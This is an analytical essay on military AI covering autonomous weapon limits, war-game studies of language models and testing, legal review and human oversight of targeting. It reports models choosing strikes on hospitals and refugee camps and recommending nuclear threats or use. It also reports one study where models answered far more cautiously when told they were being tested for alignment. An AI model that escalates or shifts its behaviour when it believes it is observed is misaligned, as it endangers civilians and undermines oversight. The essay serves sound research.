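A commander can reduce the risk to civilians by limiting how long a drone searches and how many charges it carries, even if its recogniser doesn't improve. Suppose an autonomous drone is allowed to attack vehicles in an area crossed by one lane, and 12 civilian vehicles use the lane each hour. About two civilian vehicles will come within its reach if it searches for ten minutes, and about 72 if it searches for six hours. The shorter search cuts the exposure by a factor of 36. If the drone carries one charge, it can make only one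 mistaken attack, however poor its model is.

The article's example is an enemy headquarters in a city. The building usually contains five to ten civilians, and an office block next door holds a few dozen workers in the daytime. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the headquarters, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone is likely to shoot three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the attacker must use the drone instead, since the law requires him to minimise civilian harm.

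The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of three to five, which comes from experience with the drone in other places. If this building is unlike those places, the estimate could be badly wrong. Even then, as long as the drone stays inside, it can kill at most the ten civilians there, whom the bomb would have killed anyway. But if it gets out and reaches the office block, it could kill more people than the bomb. The attacker can therefore tolerate a poor forecast of what the drone will do indoors, but he needs to be very sure that it can't leave.

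Some limits are much more dependable than others because they don't rely on the model. A drone can't fire ammunition it doesn't have or fly after its battery is empty. A boundary on a map is weaker, since it relies on the drone's estimate of its own position, and an enemy can jam or falsify navigation signals. A limit on the type of target may be weaker still. If the commander allows attacks only on tanks, the limit fails whenever the recogniser mistakes something else for a tank. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* accepts that some anti-tank weapons may attack heavy construction vehicles. This kind of limit is stronger when the target has a signature that civilian objects almost never share, such as the speed and heading of an incoming missile.

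The dependable limits would hold for a learning weapon too, because retraining doesn't add fuel or ammunition. Areej also wants clear limits on where and when adaptive systems may operate, along with continuous monitoring and a reliable way to deactivate them. But such limits can make a weapon less effective. A drone that may search for only ten minutes will miss a launcher that arrives in the eleventh. In a crowded city, a weapon confined to a small area for a short time can still have so many civilians within reach that the limits are useless.

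Taddeo and colleagues suggest adapting a rule from industrial safety to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Users would make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until any further reduction would demand an unreasonable sacrifice. They would accept less risk for decisions with graver consequences. The rule does not set a numerical limit, and Taddeo and colleagues admit that it would not be sufficient alone.

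Such limits are much harder to set for software that advises commanders. A drone with a faulty model is dangerous within its range, but a faulty target list can send aircraft and missiles anywhere in the theatre for as long as the staff trust it. Commanders could cap the number of targets the software may propose in a day, but this depends on people keeping to the cap when they are under pressure to strike more. They could also restrict the databases and tools that an AI agent can use, but the software barriers that enforce this may have undiscovered gaps.

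## How language models behave in simulated crises

Commanders can limit a drone's fuel and ammunition, but they have no equally dependable way to limit bad advice, so it matters what language models tend to recommend in a crisis. Researchers study this by having a model play a head of state, a commander or an adviser in an invented crisis. The model reads a description of the situation and usually picks from a fixed list of actions, though some tests let it write its own. Researchers score the choice, for example by how far it escalates the conflict or whether it breaks the law of armed conflict. They repeat each test because a model can give different answers to the same question.

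Some tests consist of a single question. Others last many turns, and the model reads what happened in earlier turns before it chooses again.

### Strikes on civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models would choose unlawful targets in 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each run, one model played all six unnamed nations, and each nation took up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. Of the 30 available actions, 15 were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

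All three models attacked civilian targets, Llama in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, although only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant. Drinkall also estimated the casualties from each strike on a dual-use or civilian target, based on three historical attacks. The estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

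To test for regional bias, Drinkall set equal numbers of runs in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but Gemini and Llama hit more dual-use targets in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. With only ten runs per model in each region, he could have missed small or moderate differences.

The six nations could take up to 252 actions in a run, so a program that picked at random would have struck civilian targets about 42 times. Even Llama clearly avoided civilian targets most of the time. But a staff officer who proposed bombing a refugee camp even once would probably lose his job. Because the menu made it obvious which targets were civilian, the test measured whether models would attack civilians knowingly. It can't show how well they would recognise civilians from real intelligence.

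### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of two nuclear powers, in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

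In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight against the others. It also reached full-scale nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level of escalation, which a rule that simulates accidents then raised. Only Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

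The rules of the game explain some of the aggression. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who made a concession would therefore usually lose ground. Both sides lost forces in heavy fighting, but the game had no voters, allies or destroyed cities to make a leader regret winning. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne did not use the companies' top-tier models.

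A much larger test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put each of 9,514 multiple-choice prompts to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. They work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that helps build planning software for the Pentagon. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

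Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because the countries' real nuclear doctrines differ.

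Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on nuclear arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

### Do newer models repeat the findings of 2024?

Two early studies shaped research on language models in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models playing nations in a war game. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth et al. (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

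Later models behave much like those Rivera and colleagues tested. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 from 12 newer models. The models Payne tested also escalated, and those that Jensen and colleagues tested still gave unstable advice. However, how often models use nuclear weapons depends so heavily on the game that there is no clear trend from 2024 to 2026.

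Models also remain sensitive to the scenario. But the evidence comparing them with human experts still comes mainly from the models of 2024, because the studies by Drinkall, by Payne, and by Jensen and colleagues had no human players. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models played 3,604 games about the sovereignty of Greenland, had none either. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which puts models through exercises designed to train people, reports that systematic comparisons with human decisions are scarce. We therefore don't know whether today's models are more aggressive than the officers they would advise.

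### Different answers from one model, and from different models

Jensen and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much a model's answers vary between runs. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which could have caused some of the disagreement, but the models showed little preference for any position on the list.

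The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, and 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in the crisis scenarios.

An average doesn't show a commander whether a model's advice varies between scenarios or between repeated answers to the same scenario. Suppose two models each recommend a nuclear threat in 20% of their answers. The first recommends it in the same 20 scenarios out of 100 every time, while the second has a 20% chance of recommending it in any scenario. If five officers separately ask the second model about the same scenario, the chance that at least one is advised to threaten nuclear war is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With the first model, all five would get the same advice.

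Testers could find the first model's 20 scenarios before a crisis and warn its users about them. With the second model, a commander can't tell from one answer whether the advice is typical or a fluke. Asking several times would show him that the model's answers vary, but he may not have time or know to do it. DeepSeek was closer to the second model, since 78% of its nuclear recommendations came from prompts where some runs recommended going nuclear and others didn't.

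Consistency doesn't guarantee good advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the crisis scenarios but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of scenarios.

Differences between models are more of a problem for buyers. A department that replaces one model with another may change the advice its commanders receive, even if nobody has chosen a more aggressive policy. This could happen often under Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new commercial models.

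### Small changes in wording

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed only the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. Launching nuclear weapons always guaranteed victory, and the prompts did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times.

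In one scenario, the country was certain to win without a launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of the English runs, but in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent told it to do all its analysis in English, launches in the English version rose to 93%. When told to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37% of the English runs. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

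Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war to change another government's policy. Some of the models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were newer than those in the other studies. He added one sentence to a prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values." He also varied the chance of success, public support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost, and collected 12,800 ratings.

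The extra sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for all 20 models. It also changed what the ratings depended on. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12 models when it was included. This was mostly because the chance of success and public support mattered less, and only some models gave more weight to civilian deaths.

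A war to force a change of policy would normally violate the UN Charter, so an adviser who applied the law should answer close to zero whatever the forecasts. More importantly, if a military tells a model it is being tested, the test results may be a poor guide to the advice the model gives afterwards. Chupilkin does not claim that the models deceived anyone, and a subtler cue might have had a smaller effect.

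The design of a test can matter more than the model. GPT-5.2 appears in three of these studies. It launched nuclear weapons in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, usually held back in Payne's games until there was a deadline, and recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. These results measure different things, but they make it hard to call GPT-5.2 either hawkish or dovish. League and Dawson (2026) ran a war game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation.

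### Menus and invented stakes

The actions offered to a model can encourage it to escalate. Drinkall acknowledges that models may have been more aggressive because half the actions on the list were strikes. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. The alternatives they wrote mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 alternatives across all subjects had a nuclear element. A fixed list can therefore make a model look more rigid than it would be in conversation.

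The invented stakes could bias the results in either direction. A model that treats a crisis as a board game may launch because nobody will die. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, so his launch rates leave out refusals that a real adviser might encounter. But a model that recognises a test may be more cautious than it would be in service, as Chupilkin's results suggest.

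### From a game to an adviser

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is therefore much more likely to influence such a decision through advice than to make it. But in Drinkall's and Payne's games, the model's choice took effect at once, and nobody could overrule it. Touchent and Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice, but no leader received it.

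A model's advice could still make a crisis worse, even if the commander rejects its most dangerous suggestion. Suppose a staff asks a model for three ways to respond to a border incursion, and it proposes a diplomatic protest, a limited missile strike and a nuclear threat. The commander picks the missile strike because it looks moderate beside the nuclear threat. If the most forceful option had been to move troops, he might have sent a protest.

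Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify leaders' existing blind spots and give them more information than they can absorb in a crisis, even if it never recommends aggression. A multiple-choice test would not detect this danger.

To measure how a model's advice affects officers' decisions, researchers would have to give similar officers the same crisis, provide the advice to only some of them, and compare what they decide. They would also have to set up the model as a headquarters would, with the headquarters' own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues call for both kinds of research. Until someone does it, the simulations can show that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice, but not how often an officer would follow it.

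### What the three positions can draw from this

Nobody has shown that a language model makes a human commander escalate, and the rate of nuclear use in the largest test was low. Supporters of rapid adoption can fairly cite both points, but the low rate doesn't prove that the models are safe, because nuclear threats were frequent and answers unstable in the same test. The results are also a reason not to field each new model within weeks without first comparing its advice with that of the model it replaces.

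The simulations give limited support to the case for a treaty, because they tested language models that choose policies and targets from a list, while the weapons that treaty supporters want to ban would mostly rely on much narrower recognition software. A protocol built on the September characterisation would probably also not cover decision-support software, including a model that recommends a nuclear threat to a president. Addressing that risk would require a separate rule for advisory software.

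The results support withholding lethal authority from the general-purpose models in these tests. A model that chooses a nuclear option in one run and a peaceful one in the next is not dependable enough to act alone, and the civilian strikes Drinkall reports support the same conclusion. This fits Amodei's warning about Claude's reliability, although none of the studies tested Claude in a weapon. But a ban on autonomous firing would still allow militaries to use the same models as advisers, and Jensen and colleagues do not say how consistent a model should be before a commander relies on it.

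## Can testing and legal review keep up with a system that changes?

Before an army relies on a machine, someone has to decide how reliable it must be and show that it meets that standard. Armed forces usually do this by writing requirements, testing the machine in the laboratory and the field, reviewing its legality, authorising its use, monitoring it in service and checking each update. Engineers and lawyers designed these steps for equipment that changes only when someone deliberately changes it, so an adaptive system causes problems at every step.

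Suppose an army is buying an autonomous drone that searches for and attacks truck-mounted rocket launchers. The enemy keeps changing its camouflage, so the army wants to retrain the drone's recognition model every three days, the longest interval that West and colleagues proposed for Australia. The drone's figures are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real one.

### Writing the requirements

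A contract might require that the drone attack fewer than one in 1,000 of the harmless vehicles it sees, on certain kinds of terrain and in certain weather. This assumes that officials know the task and the conditions when they sign. But the army wants a model it can retrain because it doesn't know what the enemy will do next.

Officials therefore need to specify in the requirements what the model may learn, how soon it must recognise a new camouflage pattern and which abilities it must never lose. A neural network can get worse at an old task when engineers train it on a new one, which AI researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model that learns to spot launchers under netting might become worse at telling launchers from ambulances.

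The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that companies sometimes offered AI products to federal agencies that had set no specific requirements for AI. The finding covers the whole federal government, not just the armed forces. Without such requirements, a tester can measure what a product does but has no standard for deciding whether it is good enough.

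### How many trials are enough?

In the laboratory, engineers can run a model on thousands of recorded images overnight, but field tests are slow because someone has to fly the drone, place the vehicles and clear the range. Anyone who relies on either kind of test assumes that soldiers will use the same model that passed.

Suppose the drone has a probability *p* of failing each trial, and one trial doesn't affect another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want to know how high *p* could be before such a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

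(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the army can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the army can claim a failure rate below about 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if there is a single failure.

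If the army can run 50 field trials a day, 3,000 will take 60 days. The three-day cycle leaves time for only 150, which could show at most that the failure rate is below 2%.

The calculation is also wrong if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the army collects 3,000 images by taking 100 on each of 30 flights over the same range. The images from one flight share light, weather and vehicles. In the extreme case, where the model gets either all or none of a flight's images right, the army has in effect run only 30 trials and can claim only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

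The trials must also resemble the battlefield. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 clean trials took place in open country and 300 in a city. The overall bound is 1 in 1,000, but the bound for the city alone is 3/300, or 1 in 100. An army that then fights mainly in the city has a bound ten times weaker than the overall one. If none of the trials included smoke, the army has no statistical bound for smoke.

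Even realistic trials have a weakness, because the enemy doesn't choose situations at random. If the drone's model misses one launcher in 1,000 and the enemy learns why, the enemy can disguise every launcher the same way. The drone might then miss nearly all of them, even though the test result was correct at the time.

### Testing the next version

After the first retraining, the army's 3,000 clean trials of the old model are good evidence about the new one only if the two behave much alike. The army can't assume that they do, since retraining on even a little new data can change a network's output on pictures that seem unrelated to the new data.

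Engineers can, however, measure the difference by running both versions on the same 3,000 recorded scenes, drawn independently from the conditions in which the drone will fly. If the versions never disagree, the rate of disagreement is probably below 1 in 1,000. Adding the old model's failure rate, which is at most 1 in 1,000, puts the new model's failure rate below 2 in 1,000. Because either bound could be wrong, the army's confidence falls from 95% to about 90%.

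Comparing the old and updated versions on recorded scenes takes hours instead of weeks. But an update that recognises new camouflage must produce different results from the old version in some scenes, and people have to inspect those differences. The recorded scenes also can't include a disguise that nobody has filmed yet.

Frequent updates also give a bad model more chances to pass by luck. A model that averages 3 failures per 1,000 trials has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without one. If engineers try 20 such models, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Testers can reduce this risk by hiding some test scenes from the engineers and by reporting how many candidates failed before one succeeded.

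### When an update needs a new weapons review

For the weapons review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires, lawyers need to know what the drone attacks, where it will fly, how long it will search and how often it mistakes a farm truck for a launcher, as well as what its blueprints show. Their approval depends on these facts remaining true, and retraining can change some of them without changing the drone's name or hardware.

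According to the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews, states should also review existing weapons that they modify, but the guide was written long before engineers might modify a weapon twice a week. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 exempts a variant of an approved autonomous weapon from a new senior review unless its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. That rule covers approval by senior officials, not the lawyers' review, but the same criteria would suit both. It is difficult to decide which differences are substantial.

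One workable answer is for the lawyers to write down the facts they relied on. An update, or a new way of using the weapon, would need a new review if it made any of those facts untrue. For the drone, this might work as follows:

- Engineers retrain the model to recognise the same launchers under new netting. The army repeats the tests, but needs a new review only if mistakes exceed the rate the lawyers accepted.
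- Engineers add fuel lorries to the list of targets. This needs a new review however well the model recognises them, because civilians drive fuel lorries too.
- Commanders move the drone from open country to a city. This needs a new review even though nobody has touched the software.
- An operator lowers the score at which the drone attacks. This takes seconds, but it needs a new review if the lawyers approved only higher scores.

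Small changes can add up. Suppose each update may raise the share of harmless vehicles that the drone attacks by 0.01 percentage points. After 20 updates, or 60 days, the share could triple from 0.1% to 0.3%. Engineers should therefore compare each version with the last one the lawyers reviewed, as well as the one before it.

A weapon that kept learning in flight would be much harder to review, because there would be no separate update to send to the lawyers. They would have to approve the learning process and everything it might lead the weapon to do. If testers couldn't put limits on that behaviour, the lawyers would have little basis for approval. States have not agreed on how to handle even the simpler cases. In September, the CCW's expert group left unfinished its work on how to review modified weapons.

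### Authorisation and monitoring

An official can authorise thousands of copies of a weapon with one signature because the copies are all alike. If each brigade retrains its drones on its own footage, the copies will differ, and the army might have a dozen models under one name. The official could authorise a single model for everyone, which would make each brigade wait for the next common version, or authorise a procedure for changing models and trust each brigade to follow it.

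Monitoring depends on people finding out when the machine is wrong. After a strike deep in enemy territory, they may be unable to inspect the wreckage. Engineers can watch for indirect signs, such as falling confidence scores or images that look unlike the training data. But neither sign would appear if the machine made a mistake with high confidence in a scene that resembled its training data.

Rapid updates also leave too little time to learn much about any one version. Suppose an update triples the rate at which the drone mistakes harmless vehicles for launchers, from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and analysts can check its output on 100 harmless vehicles a day. Over the three days before the next update, they have a 41% chance of seeing no mistakes, compared with 74% for the previous version. Three days without a mistake would therefore be weak evidence that the update had not made the drone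 more dangerous.

### Three ways to control updates

An army can approve limits on change in advance. Lawyers and testers agree on which target types, settings and error rates are acceptable, and engineers may then release any version within those limits. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar system for medical devices that use AI, in which a manufacturer can get a plan for future changes approved together with the device. Most of the delay comes at the start, because the reviewers have to examine a range of possible versions. After that, an update can go out in days. The weak point is the limit on the error rate, which is harder to check than a limit on search time because it depends on the quality of the trials.

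A second option is to freeze the model for combat. The drone may collect data on its missions, but engineers retrain the model at home and soldiers use only versions that have passed testing. This makes every copy identical and gives testers time to gather evidence. It adds no delay to a mission, but it slows adaptation. If the army releases a new version every three months and the enemy changes its camouflage a week after a release, the drone's model will be out of date for about twelve weeks. For an AI agent built on a language model, testers would also have to freeze its instructions, documents and saved notes, or test how much changes to them affect its behavior.

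The most cautious option is to repeat the full tests after each update. At 50 trials a day, the army could show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for only about six versions a year. If it accepted a limit of 1 in 100, the trials for each version would take six days, still twice as long as the planned update cycle.

Armies can and probably should combine these approaches. The drone could fly with a frozen model. Engineers could replace that model within approved limits after a quick comparison on recorded scenes, and testers could run a full set of field trials every few months. But there would be weaker evidence for each quick replacement than for the version that went through the field trials. Commanders could therefore use a new version only where there are few civilians until it has a track record.

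### What auditors found at the Pentagon

Such schemes depend on somebody doing the checks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit dated 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies its tenets for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. A 2022 plan turned the six tenets into 64 tasks. It made the department's chief digital and AI officer responsible for guidance, but left the armed services and defence agencies to apply much of that guidance to their own projects.

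GAO surveyed ten officials from different parts of the department, each about one AI project. KJZZ reported that six had identified operational risks, four said requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it was fielded. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the other seven expected monitoring, and that nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

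The four projects whose officials had found no risks may deserve more attention than the six whose officials reported some, because a team that looks hard for risks usually finds them. The answers about monitoring are more troubling, because an army can't tell that an adaptive system has got worse if nobody is monitoring it.

Teams at an early stage might reasonably not have decided who would monitor the system. GAO cautions that its sample of ten projects can't show how common these problems are across the department, which counted 378 AI projects in February 2026. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't show whether Hegseth's push for speed in January 2026 made the checks worse.

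The evidence about the central office doesn't depend on the sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts, and that 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished in April. The council where different parts of the department discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy with guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased.

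The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports. Hegseth's January strategy, according to GAO, describes responsible AI as using models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and an office could meet that description without doing any testing.

### Can testing run as fast as the software?

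Supporters of rapid adoption can reply that the problem is waiting for a finished product before testing it. Commercial developers run automated tests every time the code changes. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, extends this practice across the Pentagon. It tells developers to treat testing and deployment as "continuous activities, not final gates".

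The instruction also requires the responsible part of the department to define measurable benchmarks for each system that uses AI, verify before deployment that the system meets them, and keep monitoring them while it is in use. The three officials who didn't know about monitoring when they were surveyed could now cite this rule. Independent operational testers still have a role, but they are to observe development from early on and accept automated results and data from real use if these are realistic enough.

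For the drone, such a pipeline could work like this:

1. Engineers retrain the model on the latest footage.
2. Overnight, the pipeline runs the old and new versions on 100,000 recorded scenes, and blocks the release if the new one exceeds the permitted error rate.
3. Analysts inspect a sample of the scenes on which the two versions disagree.
4. The new version runs silently on several hundred drones, without control of their weapons, while the old one stays in charge.
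5. If the new version does well, it takes over. If it later gets worse, engineers restore the old one.

The silent run is the strongest argument for continuous testing. If 500 drones each see 20 harmless vehicles a day, the army collects 10,000 observations daily, far more than it could on a test range, and they come from the battlefield. Not all of these observations are independent, and analysts still have to work out what each vehicle was. The drones also need enough computing power to run two models at once. But for a recognition model with good labels, a silent run could shorten testing from months to days.

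The instruction doesn't guarantee evidence of that quality. It sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials, so each part of the department can choose an easy benchmark. It also lets officials request exceptions. A project team in a hurry would have reasons to do both, and the short-staffed division GAO described would have trouble objecting.

Another safeguard, human review, suits ordinary code better than retrained models. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a person must review and approve any change that AI makes to security- or safety-critical functions. A programmer can read a changed line of code and see what it does, but nobody can read millions of changed parameters that way, so the reviewer of a retrained model has to rely on test results.

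Legal review is the least complete part of the pipeline. The instruction does not mention the legal review of weapons, although other rules still require one before fielding. Even the 10 days that Hegseth allows lawyers for a counter-drone weapon would be too slow for the drone in this example, because engineers would produce three more versions in that time. Developers could ease this by turning the facts behind the lawyers' approval into automatic checks. The checks would hold any update that added a target type or exceeded the accepted error rate until a lawyer had looked at it. Most updates would pass without delay. Those held back would raise new legal questions that faster tests would not answer, such as whether the drone may attack fuel lorries in a city.

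## Does a person who approves the machine's output control it?

Testers and lawyers do most of their work before an attack. During the attack, armed forces usually rely on a person to approve or reject what the machine proposes. During the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. He added that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours and sometimes days. But the person who makes the final decision may have little influence on it, for example if they approve whatever appears on the screen.

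### What control requires

An officer who approves a strike controls it only if they have enough time to examine the target, information that does not come from the machine, an understanding of how the machine tends to fail, and the power to refuse.

Suppose a recognition model labels an object at the edge of a village as a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.87, and an officer must decide whether to approve a strike. If she has ten minutes but no other source, she can only look for longer at the picture the model labelled. If she has fresh drone footage but only ten seconds, she can't study it. If she doesn't know that the model often mistakes farm trucks for launchers, she won't know what to check. And if her commander wants 50 strikes by evening, she may approve one that she doubts.

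The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a broader test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They apply two conditions to the whole system, including the people who design and use it. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If commanders have reason to spare schools, a school's presence must change what the system does. Under the "tracing" condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and effects and recognises his own moral responsibility for them.

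Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. A captain who understands his ship's Phalanx gun, and switches it to automatic only when no friendly aircraft are near, might satisfy both. An officer who approves a list of targets might still satisfy neither if she doesn't understand the software that produced it. But the conditions set no minimum for how well the person must understand the system or how many reasons it must respond to.

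### A thousand targets in a day

Central Command claimed that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. One person could not examine targets properly at that rate, but several people can work in parallel.

Twenty reviewers is a reasonable number to assume. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research on an American unit that used the Maven Smart System. With twenty people, the unit matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If twenty reviewers share 1,000 targets over 24 hours, each takes 50 and has almost 29 minutes per target. Working in 12-hour shifts, the army would need forty people to keep twenty on duty throughout. If five of the twenty had to examine each target in turn, each reviewer would have less than six minutes per target.

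The first day is also a poor guide to how long reviews took, because staff could have chosen and checked many of those targets months earlier. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, which relays a Central Command fact sheet, implies only about 250 targets on the second day. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month, or about 420 a day after the first two days. At that rate, the same twenty reviewers would have had 69 minutes per target. The later targets are a better test of human review, since staff presumably had to find and check more of them during the war.

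These figures show how much time reviewers could have had, but Central Command does not appear to have published how much time they took or how many targets they rejected. Its spokesman, Timothy Hawkins, said in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) that AI screened incoming data first so that human analysts could concentrate on verification and higher-level analysis. This saves time, but analysts can't verify data that the screening has removed.

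Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its makers programmed it to do, while the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, pointed out that targeting systems don't address whether hitting more targets helps win a war. Approving targets one at a time doesn't address that either, so a campaign could be a mistake even if every approval was sound.

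### Review times in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns two Israeli systems. Gospel proposes buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender searches data on suspected fighters. In April 2024, the magazine +972 published testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described its systems as tools for analysts, and said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal criteria.

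Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders would accept. But they say this in a footnote and give no review times of their own. Without the system's logs, outsiders can't tell who is right. The testimony and the official account may both be partly true, since a rule can require an independent check that a tired officer skips.

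When a commander accepts weaker matches, the reviewer has more mistakes to catch, often in the same amount of time. It is also difficult to judge how good her information was. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) says that public reports do not make clear what data Gospel uses, although experts suggest that it draws on drone video, intercepted messages and patterns of behaviour.

### When most alerts are wrong

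A recogniser can be right 95% of the time and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose 200 of 10,000 vehicles are military, and the recogniser classifies 95% of both military and civilian vehicles correctly. It flags 190 of the military vehicles, but also 5% of the 9,800 civilian ones, which is 490. Only 190 of its 680 alerts, or 28%, are correct.

The reviewer now matters more than the recogniser. If she approves every real target and rejects 90% of the false alerts, she approves attacks on 49 civilian vehicles. If she rejects only 60%, she approves attacks on 196, more than the number of military vehicles on the list.

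Experience with the system can mislead her too. Near the front, where perhaps half the vehicles are military, 95% of the same recogniser's alerts would be correct, and she would learn to trust them. If her unit then moves to a city where 2% of the vehicles are military, nearly three in four alerts will be false, although the software hasn't changed and its scores may look the same. To know this, she needs an estimate of the share of the city's vehicles that are military, which the recogniser can't provide.

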